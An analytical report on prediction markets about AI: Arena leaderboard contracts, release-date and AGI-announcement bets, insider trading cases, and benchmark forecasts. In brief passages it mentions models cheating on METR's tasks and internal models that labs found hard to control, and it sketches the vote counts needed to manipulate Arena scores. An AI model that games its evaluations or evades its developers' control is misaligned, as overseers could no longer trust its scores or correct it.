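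Once a model has many votes, new ones move its score slowly. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes and gets 1,000 more. A score based on the new votes alone would typically be off by about 11 points, but those votes make up only one-eleventh of the total, so they typically shift the published score by about 1 point. Two snapshots of the default board fit this estimate. Between 18 and 22 November, Arena added about 50,000 votes across its models. Carbon rose from 1,526 to 1,527 and Argon fell from 1,521 to 1,520. Neon, which had just launched, dropped from 1,518 to 1,512, but its label also changed from "High" to "xHigh", so the two scores may belong to different settings of the model.

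Predicting the published order is therefore easier than working out which model people prefer. If two models have 10,000 votes each and scores 5 points apart, the margins of error imply about a 15% chance that voters as a whole prefer the lower-scoring one. But the chance that another 1,000 votes for each will reverse their published order is well under 1%. A trader can be almost certain how the contract will resolve while being fairly unsure which model people prefer, and even less sure which is more capable.

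Arena can also change how it calculates the scores. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two models. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases and warned that scores might shift slightly as it added votes from the preceding months. Arena also removes a model if its developer withdraws access within 30 days of launch, so a leader can disappear. If the site is down at noon, Polymarket uses the first check after the site returns.

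### Fifteen months of winners

DeFi Rate collected the following results and trading volumes (in millions of dollars) from the two platforms. Kalshi's figures count each contract at its $1 payout, so the two volume columns may not be strictly comparable.

| Month | Polymarket winner | Volume | Kalshi winner | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| September 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
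| October 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| November 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| December 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| January 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.56 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1.41 |
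| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.90 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.06 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | None of the listed models | 1.69 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | None of the listed models | 0.25 |
| October 2026 | Google | 4.24 | None of the listed models | 0.10 |

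Polymarket users traded about $202 million in these contracts, yet the winning company changed only twice. Always predicting the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. This rule contains some information about AI, since a company that leads one month probably still has a strong model the next. But following it takes no skill at judging new models, and it would have missed both changes.

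Kalshi's traders had a harder task because they had to pick the exact model. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models Kalshi had listed finished first, so all three contracts settled No. A trader who correctly expected Google to win could not have made money by holding any Kalshi Yes contract to settlement. The same thing happened when Anthropic won in July, Kalshi's second-busiest month of the fifteen, and in September.

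Even a listed model can lose to a newer model from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro traded at about 50% on Kalshi in early November 2025, before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, which took first place. The change of model did not hurt holders of the Google contract on Polymarket. In February 2026, Kalshi's traders had to choose between two settings of Claude Opus 4.6. At one point they priced the ordinary version at 85% and the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, at 17%. The ordinary version won that month, but the thinking version won the next four.

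Traders can make a lot of money by reading a leaderboard correctly when others misread it. According to Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, a 27-year-old day trader named Foster McCoy made $10,000 in a few hours in early August 2025, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. McCoy noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini in a "Best AI This Month" market and sold after other bettors came to agree with him. If the $10,000 all came from that stake, the price of his contracts more than tripled.

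Arena had added GPT-5 to its text board on 7 August. Traders may have misread the site by looking at the default ranking, which has style control on, when the contract used the ranking with it off. OpenAI's price on Polymarket reached 73% that month before Google retook the lead, and Google won on both platforms. McCoy didn't need to know whether GPT-5 was the more capable model. He sold early, so his trade depended on other traders noticing their mistake rather than on Gemini winning.

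McCoy had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of 2025 and made $170,000, or about 5 cents per dollar traded. Those trades covered a range of contracts, so the profit is evidence of general trading skill, but not of how much he knew about AI models.

### How far first place is from "best"

On 24 November 2026, Polymarket priced a Google win that month at 97.25% and an Anthropic win at 1.45%. This looks well founded as a forecast of what the leaderboard page would show. Google had the top three models, and two days earlier its best model was 15 points ahead of Meta's and 20 ahead of Anthropic's on the default board. Established models' scores were moving by about a point in four days, so the main risk to the forecast was a new model from another company.

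Other rankings differed on which company had the best AI. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had just ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

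Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both joined Arena's text board on 19 November, so slow listing doesn't explain the difference. On the default board of 22 November, Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 points and GPT-6.2 Astra was outside the top 15. Voters had compared both models with Google's and hadn't preferred them.

The gaps between the leading models are small, though. Carbon's lead of 11 points over Argon translates into an expected win rate of

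1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 51.6%.

Carbon would win about 516 of 1,000 battles against Argon. Even against Fable 5.2, which it leads by 25 points on the default board, Carbon would win only 53.6% of the time. A contract pays the same for a lead of 1 point as for a lead of 100, so its price can be near 100% even when the models are almost evenly matched.

The prompts people submit also limit how much a model's ability affects its score. Arena's heading for the text board is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and in November 2025 Arena classified only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level. Suppose a new model won 80% of its battles on expert-level prompts and was evenly matched on everything else. Its overall win rate would be 0.055 × 80% + 0.945 × 50% = 51.65%, which is worth between 11 and 12 points, about as much as Carbon's lead over Argon. If it won 60% of the expert-level battles,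 the gain would be less than 4 points, and a slightly more pleasant style in everyday answers could add more.

Voters can also miss mistakes. Arena acknowledges that people find it difficult to check an answer's claims, and that votes may not always reflect accuracy. It has added an optional ranking that combines votes with a measure of factual accuracy, but the monthly contracts don't use it.

Newer models can lose these contracts to older ones. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contract for June 2026, although Anthropic had since released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. By 30 June, those three models had been on the text board for ten weeks, three and a half weeks and almost three weeks, respectively. They had time to overtake Opus 4.6, but voters didn't prefer them by enough. A later Arena board had Fable 5 at 1,506 and Opus 4.6 at 1,505, which corresponds to a 50.1%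 win rate for Fable 5. Luck or the style setting could easily decide the order of two models that close.

Epoch AI's index puts Opus 4.7 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, at 156.3 against 155.6, so the two rankings disagree only slightly about those models. They may disagree about Fable 5 because improvements on long or difficult tasks do little for the short exchanges that most voters judge. It would have been a mistake to treat Kalshi's June result as evidence that Anthropic had made no progress since February.

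Still, users' preferences are a real, if narrow, outcome. A business choosing a chatbot for the general public has good reason to care which answers people like. Arena's voters also ask their own questions, so developers can't simply train a model on a fixed set of answers, as they can with a published exam.

Over longer periods, the board does reflect progress in AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won Kalshi's contracts from August to October 2025, ranked 95th on 22 November 2026. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked 307th, and an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 346th. Forecasts of how far the top score will rise over several years could therefore provide information about capability. The monthly contracts instead depend on the order of the newest models, which are often only a few points apart.

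### Pressure on the leaderboard

A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to tune models for Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard in an "experimental" version. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, explains that this wasn't the model Meta had released to the public, and quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, said it was adding the public version, and tightened its policies. If the customized version had ranked first when a contract was checked, a bet on Meta would presumably have won.

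Critics soon argued more broadly that large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, that these companies received more data from the battles than developers of open models did, and that Arena retired many models without notice. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this, saying that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

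The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains by picking the best of many noisy scores. LMArena said the critics' estimate of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena called such boosts minimal, and they are for someone choosing a chatbot. But Carbon's lead over Argon is also 11 points, so a boost of that size could decide a monthly contract if the check came before new votes had erased it.

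The critics had also submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise, since the margins of error, around 20 points or more, overlapped. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that two equally able models can score 15 points apart.

Arena has since changed several of its rules. In September 2025, it began labelling a score "preliminary" if it came from anonymous tests before release, until enough new votes had arrived. In its April 2026 policy, Arena explicitly allows companies to test several versions and promises a public list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Companies may still pick the best of many versions. DeFi Rate mentions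 no exclusion for preliminary scores in either platform's December rules, so a preliminary score could settle a contract.

People could also manipulate the votes. Research on vote manipulation has examined ways around the anonymity of the battles, since a voter who can recognize a model from its answers can support it every time it appears. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes and wins half its battles. Raising its score by 11 points would take about 330 extra wins. The manipulator can't choose which models appear, so if this one appeared in one battle out of 50, getting those wins would take about 16,500 battles.

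Arena has filtered out voters with statistically unusual patterns since September 2025, and in January 2026 it began checking more consistently for answers that reveal a model's identity. A manipulator would have to get past both, probably with many accounts. But when two models are only 2 points apart, about 60 extra wins would close the gap, and anyone holding a large position in the contract would have a reason to try.

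## Release dates, product names and inside information

A model can't lead a leaderboard until its company makes it available, and traders also bet directly on when that will happen. Other contracts depend on whether a company uses a certain product name or announces that it has reached a milestone. The company's decision settles all of these questions. That decision depends partly on what its models can do, but also on marketing, safety concerns, spare computing power and rivals' launches. The Information, a technology news site, reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in December 2025.

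### Estimating a release date

The simplest forecast uses only the gaps between past releases. Suppose a lab has released a new model every 10 weeks on average, and that a release is equally likely in any week, however long ago the last one was. The chance of no release for *t* weeks is then e^(−*t*/10), so the chance of at least one release within 4 weeks is

P = 1 − e^(−4/10) = 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%.

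The calculation uses only dates, so the answer is 33% whether the past models were breakthroughs or minor updates. The estimate can rise even when progress doesn't speed up. Suppose a lab's models improve by 12 points a year on some test. If it releases four models a year that each add 3 points, the chance of a release within 4 weeks is 26%. If it releases 12 models a year that each add 1 point, the chance is 60%.

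If the release rate is constant, the probability also falls as the deadline approaches without a release. With one week left, it is 10%. A falling price may therefore reflect only the passing of time. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) found this in 22 Polymarket contracts on formal regulatory decisions that resolved Yes. Their prices had typically drifted away from Yes before the event, and adjusting for the approaching deadline removed nearly all of that drift.

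A constant rate is a poor assumption for a lab that works to a schedule. If its releases always come 8 to 12 weeks apart, then 2 weeks after one release, another within the next 4 weeks is impossible. Once 8 weeks have passed without a release, one within the next 4 weeks is certain. The formula gives 33% in both cases.

Forecasts can also go wrong when they combine labs that release models at different rates. Nechepurenko found that a constant rate fitted a mixed set of 57 regulatory, military and corporate events badly, but fitted the 22 regulatory decisions alone reasonably well. Something similar could happen with AI labs. Suppose half of all labs release a model every 5 weeks on average and the other half every 20 weeks. If a new lab has released nothing for 10 weeks, there is an 82% chance that it is a slow one, so a release next week is less likely than it was at the start of those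 10 weeks.

Traders therefore look for more specific evidence. Companies like to launch products at their own conferences, whose dates are public. They may also give selected customers early access, test a model on Arena under a code name, or let staff post hints on social media. Suppose a code-named model is four times as likely to appear on Arena when a release is less than 4 weeks away. Seeing one would raise the 33% chance to 66%. A trader can make this adjustment without reading any of the model's answers.

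Leaks have a similar effect. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reports that after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the price on a GPT-5.5 release by 23 April 2026 reached 93%, up from 64% a week earlier. The price on a release by 30 April rose from 89% to 98.9%. Dividing the earlier deadline's price by the later one's, as Fan and colleagues did for the Iran strikes, gives the chance of a release by the 23rd, assuming there is one by the 30th. That chance rose from 72% to 94%. Traders were already fairly sure that GPT-5.5 would come out in April, and they mostly learned about the day.

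### The GPT-5 contracts

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people used "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next big advance in AI. Question writers had to decide whether they were asking about the advance or the name. A Polymarket contract that expired in September 2024, reproduced by Orrery, counted either a product named GPT-5 or a model that improved on GPT-4 in the way GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but excluded GPT-4.5.

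Polymarket's contract on a release by 31 July 2025 kept this test and added rules about access, according to the copy on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. The public had to be able to use the model. An open beta or open waitlist was enough, but a closed beta or other private access didn't count. The main resolution source was official information from OpenAI, with credible news reports as a further check.

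Under these criteria, a disappointing model would have counted if OpenAI had named it GPT-5. If OpenAI had released a much better model under another name, the resolver would have had to judge whether people recognized it as GPT-4's successor.

OpenAI released advances under names other than GPT-5. In September 2024, it introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics. OpenAI restarted its numbering at 1 to mark the change. In February 2025, it released GPT-4.5, a very large model that the contracts explicitly excluded. It had planned to offer o1's successor, o3, only as part of GPT-5, but changed its mind and released o3 separately in April. A forecaster who expected the public to get o3's abilities by that spring would have been right, but would have lost a bet that GPT-5 would be out by then.

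GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, a week too late for the July contracts. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) had already resolved No. Polymarket also offered contracts on single days, including the days just before and after the release. Struct lists $245,000 in trades by 307 people on the contract for 6 August, and $130,000 by 359 people on the one for 8 August. GPT-5 would have been the same model on any of the three days, so knowing exactly how good it was would not have helped traders choose between them.

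### Announcing AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. People disagree about what would qualify, so some contracts depend only on whether a company says it has built AGI.

One Polymarket contract, shown on Struct, resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that OpenAI has created an AGI. The contract sets no test for the system and doesn't require outside experts to agree. In December 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of such an announcement in 2026 at 11% to 15%, according to The Information.

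Kalshi has a broader contract that covers any company. Under the rules given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Claiming an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system doesn't count. A private company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed news outlets have covered its financing or corporate profile.

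In June 2026, this contract gave a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029. A probability that high could come from many companies that each have a small chance of making the claim. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would make it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, even if none of them had built an AGI. A more careful lab could also build one and call it something else, and the contract would stay open.

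The later deadlines also suggest that traders weren't forecasting technical progress alone. Kalshi's prices were 71% for an announcement before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has made the claim by the end of 2028, these prices imply a 19% chance that one will in 2029. If none does in 2029 either, the chance for 2030 is only 7%. One would expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves. Perhaps traders think that any company willing to use the word will use it early. They may also be reluctant to tie up money until 2031, in which case the later prices are too low.

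In December 2025, Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI itself would arrive before 2036. That is much later than Kalshi's prices suggest, but the two groups traded at different times, so the questions' wording may explain only part of the gap.

### Models that exist but stay private

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

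This would have counted as private access under the access rules of the GPT-5 contracts, so a contract with those rules and a May deadline would have resolved No, even though outside organizations were already using the model.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Struct later showed prices of 100% on Polymarket's contracts for the release of "a Claude Mythos model" by 9 June and by 10 June. Together, the two contracts had attracted about $2 million in trades. The traders were betting largely on when Anthropic would consider such a model safe enough to offer. Even after the launch, the public couldn't use the model's full abilities, because Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

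The gap between private and public models may have grown since then. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

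If labs do hold back their strongest models, people could easily misread a drop in release forecasts. Suppose safety concerns double the average gap between a lab's releases from 10 weeks to 20. The chance of a release within 4 weeks then falls from 33% to 18%. This might look like slower progress, even though the lab is waiting because its models have become more capable.

### People who know the schedule

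An employee who has seen a launch plan can forecast the release date without studying the gaps between past releases or waiting for leaks. This employee is the mechanism specialist from the earlier probability model and may never have used the new AI.

In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. The Information found that four of them together made over $13,000. The trades added to suspicions that staff at AI companies were betting on their employers' plans, though an outsider who followed the rumors closely could have made the same bet. By then, more companies were making sure that their bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets.

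OpenAI confirmed that it fired an employee in 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the magazine Wired at length, describes this as the first confirmed dismissal of its kind at a large technology company. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

The same report includes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023. They came from 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts that Polymarket traders use. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

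The number of new accounts that made large, correct bets is suspicious, although one person could control several wallets. New customers also tend to arrive when a launch is in the news. To judge how unusual the pattern was, one would need to know how many new wallets made large bets on launches that didn't happen.

US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over bets on the company's search data rather than its AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's "Year in Search" lists, which he had allegedly seen before Google published them. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the material came from a tool available to all employees,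 so many others could have made the same trades. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

The law on such bets is still unsettled. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that in October a judge was considering whether the soldier's bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was insider trading. Prosecutors accuse him of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000. Polymarket has begun reporting its own customers, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026).

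Polymarket had earlier been more welcoming of inside information. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi forbids insider trading, and in 2026 it banned two people accused of it. The rules of its AGI contract exclude anyone with material non-public information, presumably including an employee who had seen a draft of the announcement.

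### The leaked extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 20 May, a Manifold user who knew about the plan created play-money markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

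Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price for May from 50% to 10%. Then people who knew about the statement began buying Yes. One of them later said they had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date. The Center asked the creator to delete the market, fearing an early leak would weaken the launch. The creator sold their Yes shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets.

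The insiders also tried to hide what they knew. They filled the comments with jokes, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. The site's top trader was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but couldn't work out the date. This trader put the chance for May at 55% and bet against it, but also bet that the statement would appear by June or July. The Center published the statement on 30 May.

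The AI researcher Katja Grace had signed the statement and heard a rumor about when it would come out. Grace stayed up refreshing the web page, waited until the statement was public to bet, and moved the price from 59% to 92%.

### Accuracy and its price

Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, argues that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, which hurts other traders but helps people who want information. The Manifold market partly supports this. A forecast of 10% would have earned a Brier score of 0.81 and one of 55% a score of 0.20, so the insiders made the price much more accurate. At least a week before a statement appeared, several outsiders had worked out that it was coming. But the insiders profited by keeping the price well below what their information justified, and the release date remained unclear to others until almost the end.

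Insiders can also make a market worse for everyone else. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the outcome is Yes has a 50% chance of paying out, one trader in five knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the outcome will be Yes, all the insiders and half of the others, or 60% of traders, want to buy. If it will be No, only 40% want to buy. Someone who sells a contract must therefore assume a 60% chance that it will pay out, and needs to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, someone who buys one should pay at most 40 cents. An outsider who buys at 60 cents and later has to sell at 40 loses a third of the stake, even if nothing has happened. If such losses drive outsiders away, prices may become less accurate about everything the insiders don't know.

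The public gains little from insiders' bets on a release date. Anyone who spotted the suspicious trades on GPT-5.2 would have learned about the launch only a few days early. But the lab may respond to leaks by telling fewer of its staff about its plans. An employee with control over the schedule could also profit by changing it, for instance by betting against a Friday launch and then delaying it until Monday.

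Vague contracts may give insiders a further advantage. Nechepurenko examined 32 Polymarket contracts from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. The contracts in the largest clusters, on the 2024 US election and the conflicts with Iran and Venezuela, had the most ambiguous wording. "Maduro in U.S. custody", for example, could refer to an arrest on US soil, a capture at sea or a transfer from another country.

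Nechepurenko suggests two possible reasons for the pattern. Outsiders may find it harder to estimate how an ambiguous contract will resolve, which would make inside knowledge more valuable. Ambiguity may also delay when the public learns that the event has happened, giving insiders longer to trade. Nechepurenko declines to conclude that vague wording attracts insiders, since that would require comparing these contracts with equally vague ones where nobody had found insider trading.

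The paper's figures also can't show that insiders prefer vague contracts. By the paper's count, Nechepurenko's software couldn't match 14 of the 32 contracts (44%) to a single kind of event, although the paper's list of individual contracts marks 20 (63%) that way. Both shares are lower than the 81% of all 12,708 contracts in the study that received the same label. Many of those were sorting errors, such as matches in the video game Counter-Strike filed under military strikes. The case for a link therefore rests on reading the wording of a few famous contracts.

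None of the eight episodes involved the release of an AI model. The closest were the bets on Google's search lists, where the insider had the advantage of seeing the answers before Google published them.

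## Benchmark scores: who runs the test and what gets published

A newly released model has no benchmark score until somebody tests it. Many AI forecasting questions ask for the best score on a certain test by a certain date, so the answers depend on who runs the test, which tools and budget they allow, and whether they publish the results in time.

### From a model to a recorded score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs one of the most closely watched tests. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs.

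METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR scores a model. Testers choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a few practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check for runs where the model cheated and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a score.

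Some question writers allow for the delay. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counts models released by 31 August but gives METR until the end of October to publish. Even those two extra months may have been too few. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's page showed no updates between 8 May and 6 October, so it presumably listed no time horizon for Claude Fable 5, released in June.

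A single update can also account for most of the progress expected over a year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which covered 84% of the expected increase. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April, so the experts were partly forecasting when METR would publish a test of an existing model.

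### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a larger exercise for 2025. Its survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces the questions, five of which asked for the best score on a benchmark by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

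| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

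The survey's forecast for RE-Bench looks almost perfect, but it covered all seven of the benchmark's problems, while the outcome of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. On each problem, a model gets 0 for matching the starting code and 1 for matching an expert's solution, and the final score is the average. It matters which two problems are missing, because the estimated maximum score for a problem ranges from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven, but it would be 1.54 without the two problems with the highest maximums and 2.03 without the two with the lowest.

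Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini's score if somebody had tested them. The median of 1.1 was an excellent forecast of the published record, but it may therefore have been too low as a forecast of what AI could do.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets at each problem. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey and reported a score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues rejected this figure because it counted the best of five attempts at each problem. The benchmark grades answers with hidden tests, which a working engineer wouldn't have for picking the best attempt. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five.

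Epoch AI nevertheless lists 71.7% as the score to beat after o3. The organizers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents reasoned from the old figure of 55%. The median forecast of 88% was still too high, exceeding the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests.

Epoch AI's analysis first gave the 2025 outcome for OSWorld as 66.3%, and an edit after the year ended raised it to 72.6%. The edit doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the best AI score from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it, so a question on whether AI would match people on OSWorld in 2025 could have resolved either way.

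Even the corrected comparison is unreliable, because OSWorld's maintainers keep changing the test. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about 10% of the tasks use live web data. The human score comes from computer science students who took the original version.

FrontierMath's starting and final scores came from different testers. OpenAI measured the starting score, about 24% for o3, and Epoch AI measured the final score, 40.7%. The highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of o3 was 18.7%. The year's gain was therefore 16.7 points from OpenAI's starting figure, or 22 points from Epoch AI's.

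The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because of when people answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions 138 ranked respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. The first group's median for the end of 2025 was so low that o3 passed it before the end of 2024. The second group's median was somewhat too high, and the combined median was almost exactly right. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its median would have been far too low.

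### Expecting labs to stay silent

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and many of them expected labs to avoid publishing high scores. A high score on a hacking test suggests that a model could help with real attacks, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. These respondents were predicting how the question would resolve, as someone who wants a good forecasting score should, but labs were more willing to publish than they expected.

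A hypothetical example shows how large an error this mistake can cause. Suppose a respondent is sure that the best model will be able to solve 80% of the tasks, but thinks there is a 60% chance that labs will publish no score above 50%. The respondent's median forecast for the published score is then 50%. If the published score is 82%, the forecast misses by 32 points, even though the respondent's estimate of the model's ability was off by only 2.

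Epoch AI offers this explanation as a guess and says another likely cause is that some respondents thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from existing trends. The respondents also started from an outdated figure, because the survey gave 35% as the best score so far when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

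Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks for the published score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. With the missing task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%. The difference matters little here, but it could change how a question with a threshold of 81% resolves.

Old figures affected the survey's revenue question too. It asked for the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as publicly reported by the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth rate to $6.4 billion, the median would have been about $22 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error,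 and the rest reflects growth they hadn't expected.

The last question was what share of Americans would tell the polling firm Gallup that computers or technological advancement were the country's most important problem. Respondents expected 2%, but the answer was about 0.6%.

### A lab that grades itself

Four more questions depended on how OpenAI would rate its own models. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework divided dangerous abilities into four categories and rated each low, medium, high or critical. The survey asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report certain ratings measured before it added safeguards.

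| Category | Rating needed for Yes | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | No answer |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI built the models, tested them and published the ratings, and it could also change the scale. In April 2025, it cut the framework to three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy, so those two questions had resolved Yes.

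The persuasion question could no longer resolve because OpenAI had dropped the category from its framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. Respondents got no score on the question, even if they knew exactly how persuasive the models were becoming. The survey had asked only for the probability of a high rating, so respondents who foresaw that OpenAI would drop the category got no credit for that either.

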